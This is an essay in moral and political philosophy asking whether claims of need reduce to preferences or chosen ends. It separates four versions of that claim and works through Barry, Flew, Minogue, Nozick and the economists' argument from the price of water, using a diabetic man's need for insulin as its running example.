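# Do claims of need reduce to preferences or to chosen ends?

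## Needing, wanting and four ways to reduce one to the other

To need something is to be unable to achieve a particular purpose, or to avoid serious harm, without it. People usually treat "she needs it" as a stronger reason for helping someone than "she wants it". Philosophers disagree about whether this is justified. Some think that needs are facts about a person in their own right. Others think that needs reduce to preferences and chosen goals, so that a list of a person's preferences and goals, and of what it takes to satisfy them, would cover everything there is to say about that person's needs.

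Much of the modern dispute goes back to two writers. The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1965 that a need is always for some end and that the justification comes from that end. The philosopher David Wiggins held in 1985 that some needs have a fixed end, avoiding harm, which is part of what the word "need" means.

A man with type 1 diabetes will die within days or weeks without injected insulin. In one week he tells a friend "I need insulin", "I need a new phone" and "I need to finish this marathon". His old phone works but takes poor pictures. He has trained for the race for over a year and has told himself that finishing it will prove that the disease does not run his life. The three sentences have the same grammar and all sound natural, but hardly anyone would give them equal weight as requests for help.

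### How wants and needs come apart

A person can want something without needing it, or need something without wanting it. Smith (2009), in *What's the difference between wants and needs?*, gives the examples of someone who badly wants an iPhone although nothing will go wrong in his life without one, and a child who needs zinc in her diet but has no thoughts about zinc. Similarly, the diabetic man needed insulin before his diagnosis but had no wish for it. A child with the same disease in 1800 needed insulin even though nobody had heard of it yet.

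The gap exists because wanting is a state of mind, and so depends on what a person believes and how he thinks of the thing. Insulin is a protein of 51 amino acids, so if the man needs insulin, he needs a protein of 51 amino acids. It does not follow that he wants one under that description, and he might well refuse it if a stranger offered it to him in those words. Wiggins made the point by denying that "need" is an intentional verb, one whose object has to match the way the person conceives of it.

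McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, accepts this and goes further, arguing that needs are not mental states at all, since trees have them, and that strictly nobody feels a need. Feelings are at most signs of needs. A man whose medicine causes thirst feels thirsty without needing a drink, and a man with a stomach injury may be short of water and crave a drink, yet need to avoid drinking. Untreated diabetes also causes a fierce thirst, so an undiagnosed man wants water when he chiefly lacks insulin.

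The contrast is less clean than these cases suggest, because "want" does not always report a state of mind. Jerzak (2018), in *Two Ways to Want?*, describes "advisory" uses of the word, in which what a person wants depends partly on information the person lacks. A pharmacist who tells a customer "you don't want that pen, it's expired" is using the word this way. One could perhaps say that the undiagnosed man wanted insulin all along in this advisory sense. If so, ignorance alone does not separate every need from every want, though a tree still has needs and no wants in either sense.

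"Need" also has two uses, which Queloz (2026) traces through the history of the word in *Needs of the mind*. Diderot's *Encyclopédie* defined a need as an unpleasant feeling that comes from noticing the absence of something one desires, whereas older writers had treated needs as demands that nature imposes from outside. German has separate words for an objective requirement (*Bedarf*) and a felt one (*Bedürfnis*). By Diderot's definition, the undiagnosed man did not need insulin, which few people would accept today. Barry and Wiggins were arguing about something closer to *Bedarf*, and the question is how far such requirements are independent of what people want.

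### Ends, satisfiers and unmet needs

*Winter is coming*, a 2023 study of how laypeople think about needs, uses the formula "S needs x in order to Φ". S is usually a person, but may be a household or a company. The thing needed, x, may be a material resource or something like a personal relationship. Φ is what S needs x for, which philosophers commonly call the end. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, uses "end" only for the aims and purposes of agents, and "outcome" in other cases. The wider use, on which an end is whatever a person needs a thing for, has the advantage of leaving the disputed question open. The man's staying alive is an end in this wide sense even if he has never decided to stay alive.

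English speakers use "need" both for the condition of needing something and for the thing that meets it, which philosophers call a satisfier. One need may have many satisfiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of recreation, which some people get from listening to music and others only from walking in the mountains. The distinction partly answers a common suspicion that a need is only a desire whose satisfaction people have come to expect, as they now expect refrigerators and internet access. A refrigerator may be a new satisfier of an old need for food that is safe to eat, though it is much less clear whether a phone with a better camera satisfies any old need.

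A preference is a comparative want, a want for one thing rather than another. An informed preference is what a person would prefer if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The undiagnosed man had no actual preference for insulin, but he had an informed one, since he would have chosen it had he understood his condition. Anyone who hopes to reduce needs to wants is therefore likely to appeal to informed preferences rather than actual ones, and the cases of ignorance above do not refute that more careful proposal.

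Needs also differ in whether they require anything now. Everyone has a standing need for sleep, including someone who has just woken from a good night. Philosophers call this kind of need dispositional. They call a need occurrent when it is pressing, as it is for someone who has been awake for 24 hours. Definitions vary slightly. McLeod calls a need occurrent when it requires satisfaction now, even if it is being satisfied, while other writers reserve the word for unmet needs. The distinction matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a need gives other people a reason to act only while it is unmet. The diabetic man needs insulin for the rest of his life, but he is in need only if his insulin pump fails. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, observes that if needing a thing implied lacking it, nobody would ever have what he needs, which is not how people talk.

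### The four claims

Someone who says that needs are "only relative" or "really just wants" may be making any of four claims, which people in the debate often fail to distinguish.

**The end-relativity claim** is that every statement "A needs X" is short for "A needs X for Y". The statement is elliptical, so it has no definite meaning until someone supplies Y. Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, compares it to "A is to the left of B", which is neither true nor false until one knows where the speaker is standing. Such ellipsis is common and mostly harmless, though it lets two people agree on a sentence while filling the gap differently. The missing part may not always be an end. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" and "Triangles need three sides", and proposes that "need" works like "must" in all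 three. It expresses what some standard requires, and the standard varies from case to case. Triangles have no purposes, so on Fletcher's account needs are still relative to something, but not always to an end.

**The chosen-end claim** is that Y is always something the needing person has chosen or wants. It has the surprising consequence that a man who intends to starve himself to death does not need food. McLeod reports that Per-Erik Liss accepted this in a book on health care need. By the same reasoning, the diabetic man would stop needing insulin if he no longer cared about living or about anything that depended on his being alive.

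**The strong-want claim** is that saying someone needs X only means that they want X very much. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whom Queloz quotes, come close to it when they deny that human needs exist and say that "[t]here are only human wants."

**The derivative-force claim** is that a need gives a reason to act only to the extent that its end is worth pursuing. For example, an arsonist may truly need a match, but nobody has any reason to give him one.

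Applied to the man's three sentences, the claims give these results.

| | "I need insulin" | "I need a new phone" | "I need to finish this marathon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-relativity | Short for "I need insulin to stay alive" | Indefinite until he adds "to take better pictures" | Short for "I need to finish it to prove that the disease does not run my life" |
| Chosen-end | True only because he wants to live, or wants something that requires it | True only because he wants better pictures | True only because he has set himself this proof |
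| Strong-want | He wants insulin very much | He wants the phone very much | He wants to finish very much |
| Derivative-force | A reason to help so far as his staying alive is worth pursuing | A reason to help so far as better pictures are worth pursuing | A reason to help so far as the proof is worth pursuing |

The strong-want claim fits the marathon best. A runner who says "I need to finish this" at the thirtieth kilometre may well be reporting only how much he wants to. The claim fits insulin worst, because the man needed insulin before he wanted it. The end-relativity claim fits the phone well. Suppose his old phone could no longer display the readings from his glucose sensor. The same five words would then concern a quite different end, and his friend would understand them differently.

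A runner with diabetes can need insulin both to stay alive and to get through a race. Philosophers call a need instrumental when someone has it because of a particular goal, and absolute when someone has it whatever their goals. Instrumentalism is the view that all needs are instrumental, and absolutism is the view that some are absolute. In *Absolute Biological Needs*, McLeod (2014) takes the absolutist view and gives the example of a house that meets two separate needs by sheltering a person and letting that person start a long-planned family.

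None of the first three claims entails the one after it. The end-relativity claim could be true even if the chosen-end claim were false. A newborn needs milk in order to live and grow, so its need is relative to an end, but newborns have no aims, as Fletcher remarks of infants' need for nourishment. Adults too, in Colton's words, need much that "we have never even thought of, let alone embraced as a goal".

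McLeod imagines a man who deliberately swallows a poison. His choice caused his need for the antidote, but now that he has swallowed the poison, he needs the antidote whatever he wants. A defender of the chosen-end claim must say that the need still depends on one of the man's aims, which is a much stronger claim than that his choice caused it.

The chosen-end claim does not entail the strong-want claim either. Suppose a traveller has chosen to go to Liverpool, and only the slow train stops there. He believes that the fast train does, and he badly wants to catch it. He needs the slow train, which he does not want at all. Although he chose his end himself, the timetable determines which train he needs to reach it.

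The strong-want claim, in turn, does not settle the derivative-force claim. Suppose a collector of beer mats says that he needs one last mat, meaning only that he longs for it. His neighbour thinks the collection worthless but gives him the mat anyway, believing that such a strong longing is itself a reason to help. The neighbour has reduced the need to a want without making its force depend on the worth of the end.

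A person can accept the end-relativity claim and reject all the others. A prison doctor who treats a diabetic murderer can grant that "he needs insulin" is short for "he needs insulin to stay alive". She can still think the claim true whether or not he has chosen to live, and whether or not he wants the injection. She can also think that his need gives her a reason to treat him before anyone has judged whether his survival is worth pursuing. An opponent will reply that she has silently judged it worthwhile. Perhaps she has, but showing this takes a further argument about reasons, beyond the observation that her sentence was elliptical. Brandon takes a different position, holding that all claims of need are elliptical and that a person's needs do not depend on what he thinks or wants, but deriving their force from our commitment to the ends.

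Even the end-relativity claim is stronger than it may look. McLeod notes that one can admit that people always need things for something, and still hold that some sentences of the form "A needs X" are true or false as they stand. Saying that the need exists only because of the end is a further step.

The practical question is whether "she needs it" can justify helping someone without further argument. That someone with a migraine needs a painkiller seems to be both a fact and a reason to give her one. Suppose the diabetic man stands outside a pharmacy without money and tells a stranger that he needs insulin. If some needs have force of their own, a stranger who believes him already has a reason to pay. If the derivative-force claim is correct, she has a reason only given a further premise, that the man's life is worth saving, which is so obvious that she supplies it without noticing. If he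 had asked for the phone instead, they would have argued about whether his purpose in having it mattered.

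## Barry: a need is always for some end, and the end does the justifying

Barry discusses need in about three pages of *Political Argument*, his first major book. *Brian Michael Barry*, Weale's (2010) memoir for the British Academy, describes the book as an attempt to classify political arguments as people in policy circles actually present them. Barry drew on cost–benefit analyses, studies of poverty, US Supreme Court judgments and newspaper articles. People who argue about policy often say that something "is needed", and Barry concluded that saying this does not give a distinct kind of reason for providing it.

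### The argument

If a councillor says that a town needs a bypass, we can ask what the town needs it for. Barry starts from the claim, in words McLeod quotes, that "it always makes sense" to ask this about a needed thing. Speakers often leave the purpose out, and Barry thought that whether good usage requires them to mention it was a matter of degree. But he thought it was an error to believe that anyone could establish a need without reference to an end.

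The answer names an end. The councillor might say that the bypass would take lorries out of the high street. Her claim is then that the lorries will stay unless the town builds a bypass, which traffic engineers can check. If they find that a weight limit would work just as well, the town does not need a bypass for that purpose.

Suppose the engineers agree with the councillor that only a bypass would remove the lorries. The council still has no reason to build it unless removing the lorries is worth pursuing, and a café owner who earns a living from the drivers may deny that it is. Repeating that the town *needs* the bypass won't help the councillor, because the café owner already accepts that nothing else would remove the lorries and disagrees only about the end. Barry therefore held that need is not an independent principle of justification, because appealing to it relies on a further view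 about what is worth bringing about.

A hospital committee that ignored this could count the same benefit twice. Suppose it gives each proposed treatment up to ten points for the improvement in health it would bring, and a member suggests five extra points for any treatment that patients need. If they need it for their health, the committee has already counted that benefit. The member may reply that the extra points are for patients in the worst condition. That could be a good policy, but it is based on a judgement about ends, namely that severe illness matters more than mild illness.

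Needs can still matter to decisions on Barry's argument. Suppose two patients will die without treatment and the hospital has one dose of a drug. Only this drug can save the first patient, but another drug in stock would save the second. The first patient needs the dose and the second does not, so the first should get it. Barry can accept this, since giving the dose to the first patient is the way to save both lives. The doctors use facts about who needs what to work out how to achieve an end they already have reason to pursue.

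### Wants, ideals and a missing premise

Barry (1965) divided political principles into "want-regarding" and "ideal-regarding" ones. As Weale explains, want-regarding principles take people's wants as given and favour satisfying them as far as possible, sometimes subject to a rule about how to distribute the satisfaction. Non-discrimination is an example, because it requires that people's chances of getting what they want not depend on their sex or skin colour. Ideal-regarding principles hold that some state of society is desirable whether or not people want it. Someone who thinks racial integration is good in itself appeals to such a principle.

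Barry argues that need does not add a third kind of principle to the want-regarding and ideal-regarding kinds. A friend might pay for the diabetic man's insulin because he wants to live, or because she thinks a human life is worth preserving whatever the person living it wants. The first reason is want-regarding and the second is ideal-regarding. "He needs it" is true in both cases, so we can't tell from it which principle she is relying on.

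Barry's argument requires the end to be worth pursuing, whether or not anybody wants it, so it does not reduce needs to wants. A toddler who needs a measles vaccination has no wish to be immune, but her immunity is worth pursuing. To conclude from Barry's argument that needs are only wants, one would have to add that nothing is worth pursuing unless somebody wants it. Everyone who accepts an ideal-regarding principle rejects that premise.

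Barry's use of the word "end" does not supply the premise either. McLeod observes that Barry never addresses whether ends have to be purposes in somebody's mind, and that it is hard to tell what he meant. Antony Flew later added a link between a person's needs and that person's own wants. Of the four claims distinguished earlier, Barry's text directly supports the derivative-force claim. On a natural reading, it also supports the end-relativity claim, although Barry did not use the idea of ellipsis. His argument does not imply the chosen-end or strong-want claims.

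### Barry's concession

Barry noticed that sentences about what a person needs differ from sentences such as "a bypass is needed". He conceded that when we say what a person needs, the context shows that the end falls within a narrow range, such as health. When someone says that a sick child needs antibiotics, for example, hearers do not wonder what the purpose is. Barry still maintained, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends".

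He seems to think that an obvious end is still an end. Someone who says "it is ten o'clock" rarely mentions the time zone, because everyone present knows it, but whether the remark is true still depends on the time zone. Likewise, if everyone agrees that a child's health is valuable, that would explain why nobody mentions it, but it wouldn't show that the reason to give her antibiotics comes from anything other than that end.

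McLeod complains that Barry asserts without argument that needs remain derivative in these cases. The complaint is fair, though Brandon has since supplied part of an argument by explaining why the range of ends is so narrow. A speaker who leaves out the end must expect the audience to fill it in without special knowledge of the person in need. Strangers cannot guess a person's private projects, but they can assume that he has to stay alive and avoid serious harm, so these become the default ends. If this is right, the range should widen when the audience knows more, and it does. An electrician's apprentice who hears "I need a connector" thinks of the lamp on the bench, not the electrician's survival. So the narrow range reflects what hearers can work out, and is no evidence that these needs have a special kind of force.

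The concession matters more in practice than Barry allowed. If claims of need usually concern health or survival, hearing one is good evidence that there is a reason to help, and a paramedic would be foolish to ask what end the need serves. But Brandon points out a danger in relying on this default. An official who keeps asking "do you really need that?" can narrow the unstated end to bare survival and then truthfully say that the applicant does not need a telephone or a bus pass. Brandon's remedy is to state the end openly and argue about whether it is worth the cost. If an applicant says that she needs the bus pass to visit her sister, the official at least has a definite end to accept or reject.

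### White and Plant

The philosopher Alan White reached a similar analysis in *Modal Thinking* (1975) by a different route, studying the everyday meaning of words for possibility and necessity. The book has a chapter on "need" alongside those on "can", "must" and "ought". In a review of the book, Wertheimer (1977) reports that White preferred to find a single meaning for each such word. White also rejected the view that speakers use these words to express something about themselves, and held that "must" and "need" concern how things stand in the world.

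Brandon (1980), in *O Reason not the Need*, builds on White's chapter and adds that "A needs X for Y" is true if X is necessary for Y in the circumstances. Water needs to reach 202°F to boil in Denver, and a person can agree with this without valuing boiling water. Brandon also offers a deliberately horrible example, that a small baby needs at least four hours in a medium oven to be well cooked. This may well be true, but it gives no one a reason to do anything.

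Some writers have denied that fact and value separate so cleanly. The philosopher of education R. F. Dearden held that teachers need a pay rise of £300 only if it is good for them to have it. Brandon replies that they may have needed exactly £300 to catch up with some other badly paid group, whether or not anyone thought catching up worthwhile. Brandon seems right when the end is stated. Dearden's view is more plausible when someone says only "teachers need £300", since the speaker then normally takes the end to be worthwhile. Brandon accepts that speakers do this, but says the evaluation comes from the context, not the statement of need.

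White and Barry therefore agree about the structure of need claims, but White wanted to know what "need" means, while Barry wanted to know whether needs justify anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts both among the critics who think that needs only appear to be objective and fundamental. This does not quite fit White as Brandon reads him, because on that reading claims of need are as objective as claims about boiling points, and the only doubt is whether needs are fundamental.

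An account of how the word "need" is used cannot establish Barry's conclusion alone. Even if every sentence about need has a place for an end, it does not follow that the reason to supply the needed thing comes entirely from that end. Wertheimer says that White's treatment of "need", "want" and "interest" untangled his own thinking, but he also warns that White too often expected philosophical results from observations about usage.

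Raymond Plant, a political philosopher who wrote about the welfare state, is closer to Barry in his interests. In *Political Philosophy and Social Welfare* (1980), written with two colleagues, he says that "[n]eeds are means to ends" and that a claim of need makes sense only once someone has specified the end. Like Barry, he makes the value of meeting a need depend on the value of the end. He departs from Barry when he asks whether there are any basic human needs. McLeod reports that Plant takes this to mean asking whether there are goals that all persons desire and want as ends in themselves.

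That makes basic needs depend on desire, which Barry had left out of his account. If a single ascetic sincerely did not care about his health, health would no longer be a goal that all persons desire, and on a strict reading nobody's need for medical care could be basic on that ground. Plant could appeal instead to what nearly everyone desires, or to what everyone would desire if well informed. Barry does not have this problem, because the ascetic's indifference does not show that his health, or anyone else's, is not worth pursuing.

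### The arsonist and the migraine

The derivative-force claim is easiest to accept for needs that depend on a particular project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an arsonist who needs a match. He really does need it, at least if he has no other way to light a fire (Brandon remarks that a flame-thrower would also work), but nobody has a reason to give it to him. Suppose a hiker with hypothermia needs the same match to light a fire and get warm. She depends on it exactly as the arsonist does, but because her end is different, anyone with a match has a strong reason to give it to her, as Barry's argument implies.

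Defenders of needs can accept all this, because they claim only that absolute needs give others a reason to act. The arsonist's need for a match is instrumental, so it is not a counterexample to their view.

A tapeworm is a harder case for them. It needs the food in its host's gut and will die without it, whatever anyone's aims are. If any needs are absolute, this one is, yet hardly anyone thinks there is a reason to keep the tapeworm fed. As McLeod interprets him, Barry combined the claim that needs exist only because of ends with the claim that they get their force from ends. The tapeworm case shows that these claims can be separated. One can reject the first, and say that the tapeworm's need depends on nobody's purposes, while still holding that a need gives a reason only if meeting it achieves something worthwhile.

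The strongest case against Barry is a person in pain, such as John, who has a migraine and needs a painkiller. Barry would say that anyone who takes this as a reason to give him one is relying on an unspoken premise, as the stranger outside the pharmacy does. Here the premise is that relieving John's pain is worth doing.

We can keep the need for a match and swap a bad end for a good one, but we cannot keep John's need for pain relief and make the relief of his pain worthless. If John wants the painkiller so that he can concentrate on a burglary, there is a reason to refuse him, but his head still hurts, and that remains a reason to help. Because this reason does not depend on what John plans to do next, it counts against anyone who traces every need to a chosen project, but not against Barry, for whom the relief of pain can itself be the end.

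A defender of needs may answer that no extra premise is required, because anyone who understands that John needs a painkiller already understands that he will suffer without one. Wiggins's view that some needs have a fixed end lends some support to this answer. But even when the end is part of a word's meaning, the end still provides the justification. An antidote is by definition something that counteracts a poison, yet the reason to give someone an antidote is that being poisoned is bad for him. The migraine case is therefore consistent with the derivative-force claim and does not show that a need can justify by itself.

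Comparing the tapeworm with the diabetic man raises a doubt about Barry's remark that the only interesting questions concern ends. Both need something to survive, and the main difference is that the man matters in a way the tapeworm does not. Barry can include this difference in the end by describing the end as the man's survival and calling that worthwhile. But it is at least as natural to say that his survival is worth pursuing because he matters. The premise that turns his need into a reason would then be about him, not about the value of an outcome. This would give needs a stronger basis than Barry allowed, though not yet an advantage over wants, since if a person matters, what he badly wants may give others a reason too.

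## Flew, Minogue and the charge that needs are wants with added authority

Barry made the force of a need depend on the value of its end, but he left open whose end it had to be. Antony Flew, a British philosopher and defender of free markets, thought it had to be the end of the person who has the need. In the fifth chapter of *The Politics of Procrustes* (1981), his attack on egalitarian politics, he argued that what a person needs depends on what that person wants or would want. Flew also believed that separating needs from wants gives officials an excuse to order people about.

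### Flew's analysis

Like Barry, Flew observes that we can always ask what somebody needs a thing for. People need food and drink to maintain life and health, and someone might need a lift to get to Manchester in the morning. Flew infers that "there is always something hypothetically imperative about any need" (quoted in McLeod). A hypothetical imperative applies only to people who have a certain aim. For example, "you must practise" applies to people who want to become excellent musicians. On this analysis, "I need a lift" means roughly that if I want to be in Manchester in the morning, I must have a lift. Similarly, "I need food" means roughly that if I want to stay alive, I must have food.

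Richard Wollheim's *Needs, Desires and Moral Turpitude* (1974) had applied "hypothetical" more narrowly, to needs such as a burglar's need for a jemmy, and set them aside. For Flew, the burglar's need is of the same kind as a thirsty man's need for water, and the main difference is that far more people want to stay alive than want to break into houses.

An imperative of this kind mentions a want without specifying whose it is. A farmer who says that a turkey needs to gain two kilos by December wants the weight for his own Christmas sales. Flew rules out basing a person's needs on someone else's wants by asserting a "logical link between a person's need and that same person's wants". If a minister says that citizens need to work longer hours, and only the minister wants the extra output, on Flew's account the citizens don't need to. This is an attractive feature of the account, since claims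 about what people need often conceal somebody else's plans for them.

Flew does not require the person to have the want at the time. He allows "hypothetical and ideal" desires to count, and says that the needs of someone too incapacitated to want anything depend on what that person would otherwise want. On this account, the diabetic man needed insulin before his diagnosis because he wanted to live and could not do so without it. If he falls into a coma, he still needs it because he would want to live if he were awake.

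Flew thus accepts the end-relativity claim and a loose version of the chosen-end claim, on which the end may be something the person would want. His analysis does not commit him to the strong-want claim, since people do not always want the means to their own ends. McLeod reconstructs two arguments for Flew's view from these remarks and thinks both fail, but Flew's political argument can be assessed separately.

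### Choices or commands

Flew had already made that argument in his 1977 essay "Wants or Needs, Choices or Commands?" We can find out what people want by asking them or watching what they choose, and each person is normally the best authority on what he wants. But a person may not know what he needs, and somebody else may know better. Flew concluded that a politics of needs favours people who consider themselves experts on what others need and how to make them have it. A government that promises people what they need can issue commands and present them as care, whereas it would have to let people choose if it promised them what they want.

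Suppose a council gives a pensioner vouchers for fresh vegetables instead of the same amount in cash. She would rather spend the money on train tickets to see her daughter. Her objection would settle the matter if the council aimed to give her what she wants, but because it aims to give her what she needs, it can treat the objection as evidence that she does not understand nutrition.

There were grounds for this worry. In *Human Needs and Politics*, Fitzgerald (1985) examined the radical political theorists Christian Bay, who distinguished needs from "wants, desires and demands", and Herbert Marcuse, who distinguished true needs from false ones. Fitzgerald argues that both derived prescriptions for politics from what they took to be empirical statements about people's real needs, and that the word "need" itself blurs the distinction between "is" and "ought". If a theorist can attribute a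 person's satisfaction with her new car to a false need, her own report that she is happy with it no longer counts as evidence against his view.

Flew made the same complaint about the word "freedom". Benjamin Gibbs (2010) reports in *Taking Liberties with Freedom* that Flew took Gibbs's book on freedom to be a plea for "new philosopher kings" who would impose their own values. In *The Philosophy of Freedom*, Flew says that in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's fictional utopia, a trained elite would control everyone else "for our own good, of course".

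Flew's argument requires the further premise that whoever can identify a need may also enforce its satisfaction. A doctor may know better than her patient that he needs insulin, but it does not follow that she may inject him against his will. People accept something like this premise for small children, but most people who believe in needs reject it for competent adults, and they can do so without giving up their belief in needs.

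Flew's analysis also creates a difficulty for him. If hypothetical and ideal desires count, someone has to work out what they are, and the person in need may be unable to. An official who tells the pensioner "you would want the vegetables if you understood your health" is appealing to the sort of desire that Flew allows. Flew could reply that hypothetical desires matter only when a person cannot speak, and that we should infer them from what she wanted before. That would keep most of the protection he wanted, but it wouldn't help with a newborn, who has no earlier wants and whose needs other people must identify.

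### Minogue on the language of needs

The political theorist Kenneth Minogue attacked talk of needs well before Flew. In *The Liberal Mind*, Minogue (1963) begins with a painter who says "I need brushes". This differs little from "I want brushes", except that it presents the brushes as a means to some important end. Minogue writes that "[d]esire may be capricious; need always claims to be taken seriously". The painter therefore says "need" when he hopes to get money out of a patron, and advertisers use the word for the same reason.

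The word "need" has one drawback for propagandists, because hearers may ask "what for?". Minogue thinks propagandists avoid this question by starting with a case where nobody will bother to ask it. People need food to survive, and hardly anyone disputes that survival is worth having. Once hearers have accepted "need" without further explanation, a speaker can apply it to things whose purpose is much more open to dispute.

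Children play a similar role in Minogue's account, because adults often have good reason to overrule what a child says it wants. He calls "Children need love" elliptical, though it sounds like an expert finding. A psychologist can report that an unloved child will probably turn out one way and a loved child another, but has no special competence to say which outcome is better. An audience that argues about whether love is "really" a need may also forget to ask how good the evidence is that love has these effects.

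Minogue seems right about the grammar here but less convincing about the example. The psychologist's science does not establish that misery is worse than contentment, but we rarely need an expert to tell us that. The objection is stronger when the outcomes are in dispute. "Boys need discipline" might mean that without it they will be unhappy, or that they will be disobedient, and a parent could care about their happiness but not their obedience.

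He also identifies the mistake of inferring that one thing matters more than another because the other depends on it. A symphony orchestra cannot play unless its members eat, but this does not make food more important than music. Minogue applies the point to a rich country that must choose between founding an orchestra and sending money for famine relief. He answers the claim that life is more important than music by asking "But to whom?", and he thinks the phrase "basic human needs" hides the sacrifice that such a choice involves.

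The inference is invalid, but the case for famine relief does not rely on it. The reason to feed starving people is that they will otherwise die, not that they will otherwise be unable to play the violin. A donor can admit that the orchestra is a real loss and still think the deaths worse. Minogue's question "to whom?" also has an obvious answer, since starving people presumably care a good deal about their lives. His better example is a starving community whose only available food is subject to a religious taboo. Its members may care more about the taboo than about staying alive, so an outsider who says they need the food is ranking survival above the taboo without admitting it.

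Minogue claims that early liberals talked mainly about desires, and that modern liberals replaced these with needs when large numbers of people with little political experience got the vote. If a government's acts must express the popular will, and rulers find that will confused or inconvenient, they require a way to interpret it. He compares needs in this role to Rousseau's general will and to the class-consciousness of the proletariat, though he grants that most people who talk about needs are mild social scientists, not fanatics. Needs are also unspecific, which suits administrators. A person may want goulash but need only food, so an official can meet the need with whatever is available and measure the result in calories.

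Minogue thus shares Flew's suspicion of experts, but not his confidence in wants. He says that people are not fully competent to say exactly what they want, because their desires change and conflict. He also complains that "need" belongs to a language built around an abstract human being without a particular way of life, a language in which "we can only say individualist things". A libertarian would be unlikely to make that complaint. Minogue's target was liberalism in general, including the version that treats each person as a self-contained unit with desires of his own.

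Suspicion of experts also came from the left. According to Theology of Work, socialists such as Marcuse and Ivan Illich charged in the 1960s that professionals and businesses manufacture needs, and the New Right made this charge central to its attack on the welfare state from the late 1970s. Critics turned the same suspicion on Marcuse himself, accusing him of claiming to know people's true needs when he said that business created false ones.

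### Nozick's barber

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Bernard Williams had argued that the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health, and that this is a necessary truth. He thought it irrational that in many societies a sick person must also have money to be treated. As Russell (1987) explains in *Nozick, Need and Charity*, Nozick takes Williams to assume that anyone who performs an activity with an internal goal, such as medicine's goal of curing people, should distribute it so as to achieve that goal. But barbering also has an internal goal. On that assumption, a barber would have to cut the hair of whoever needed a haircut most, and a gardener would have to tend the lawns that needed it most.

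Russell concedes that this defeats Williams's argument as it stands. He answers that only some needs are essential. A person may suffer serious harm or deprivation without medical care, but normally won't for lack of a haircut. The principle to defend is therefore that need should determine who gets essential goods, which has no absurd consequences for barbers. This seems a good answer, although it gives up Williams's claim that the nature of medicine settles who should get care. The reason for giving care is now the harm a patient would suffer without it, and the same reason applies to food and shelter.

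Nozick had a second complaint, which the distinction between kinds of need does not answer. *Criticisms of Williams*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, summarises it as the complaint that Williams looks only at the people who consume medical care and ignores the rights of those who must provide or pay for it. Flew held a similar view about bodies. In a passage that Reason's *Undercutting Egalitarianism* quotes, he imagines a population in which half the people are born with two eyes and half with none. He says the sighted are entitled to both eyes even though they "may not even need" them, and that giving one up for transplant would be an act of charity.

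Neither argument gives a reason to think that needs are only wants. The blind person in Flew's example plainly needs an eye, and Flew's conclusion would be less striking if that person merely wanted one. Someone who believes that needs are facts entirely independent of preference could still agree with Nozick that they create no enforceable claim on a doctor's time, and someone who thinks that all needs are wants could favour taxing the rich to satisfy the most urgent ones. The Pomona College lecturer thinks that Williams and Nozick talked past each other, because Williams was describing a rational distribution of goods and Nozick a system of rights.

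### Water at the margin

Economists have a more direct reason for doubting that needs exist. In their textbook *Universal Economics*, Alchian and William Allen ask students why it is "nonsense" to talk about vital or basic needs. They answer that there is no such thing, "except that we 'need' more of everything that is not free". What matters is the price people are willing to pay, and people decide between a little more and a little less of a thing, rarely between all of it and none.

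People who cite water as a counterexample are thinking only of drinking water, according to *Demand*, David Henderson's encyclopedia entry at Econlib. Households can save water by running larger loads of laundry or taking showers instead of baths. Most water goes to farms and factories, and farmers can change their crops or irrigation methods. The textbook *No Free Lunch* adds that each further use tends to be less urgent. A woman who rides up to a desert oasis drinks first, then waters her horse, then takes a bath, and swims last.

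Consider a man who lives alone and has a garden. The figures are invented, but the pattern is the one these economists describe.

| Price per litre | Litres bought per day | What he has given up | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2p | 150 | Nothing | 30p |
| 1p | 50 | Watering the garden | 50p |
| 10p | 15 | Showers and most laundry | £1.50 |
| £1 | 3 | Everything except drinking | £3 |

If asked how much water he needs when the price is lowest, he might say 150 litres, and a water company might plan a reservoir on that basis. Yet he could do without the last hundred litres, and the only result would be a brown lawn. In Alchian's terms, the marginal personal worth of water to him, meaning the most he would pay for one more litre, is very small when he has 150 litres and very large when he has two.

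The argument is effective against planners who treat current consumption as a requirement. Alchian used it this way in 1975, in response to an energy report from the Ford Foundation. In a passage reproduced in *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2022), he objects to talk of a need as if it were a "natural, unique, given quantity" that did not depend on price. The argument also counts against the view that needs must always come before wants. The diabetic man may accept slightly worse control of his blood sugar to run his marathon, trading a little of what he needs for something he wants.

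The argument no longer holds in the last row of the table. Other drinks can replace tap water, but only because they contain water. If the price rose to £20 a litre, he would go on buying three litres a day for as long as he could find the £60. Economists measure this response to price by the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. As a later version of the Econlib entry says, sceptics about water may mean that people would cut back only a little. One would roughly expect low elasticity where people need a thing and have no substitute for it, although an addict's demand for cigarettes may be inelastic too.

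Alchian maintains that at some sufficiently high price people will always buy less. This is probably true even of insulin, but it does not show that they need less. Suppose insulin becomes so expensive that a poor diabetic can buy none while a rich one buys as much as before. Alchian himself says that demand depends largely on income or wealth. The poor man's demand has fallen to zero, but he will die without insulin, just as the rich man would. A theory of demand leaves out what the two have in common because it measures only what people will give up to get something. As Alchian remarks, "[w]e don't have to ask why the milk is wanted". Leaving out the reasons people want things is sensible if the aim is to predict purchases, but it does not entitle an economist to conclude that none of those reasons is a need.

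### Two charges that pull apart

Critics of needs often treat two accusations as one. The first, the strong-want claim, is that "she needs it" means only that she wants it very much. The second is that the sentence expresses somebody else's judgement about what she ought to have, which that person may impose on her against her wishes.

If the strong-want claim is true, the council that insists on vegetables is mistaken. The pensioner does not want the vegetables, so she does not need them, and she can refute any expert by saying what she wants. A politics of needs would then be a politics of strong wants, which Flew would have little reason to fear. But the charge of imposition makes sense only if people are said to need things they do not want. Anyone who makes that charge must therefore admit that "need", at least as the experts use it, does not mean "want very much".

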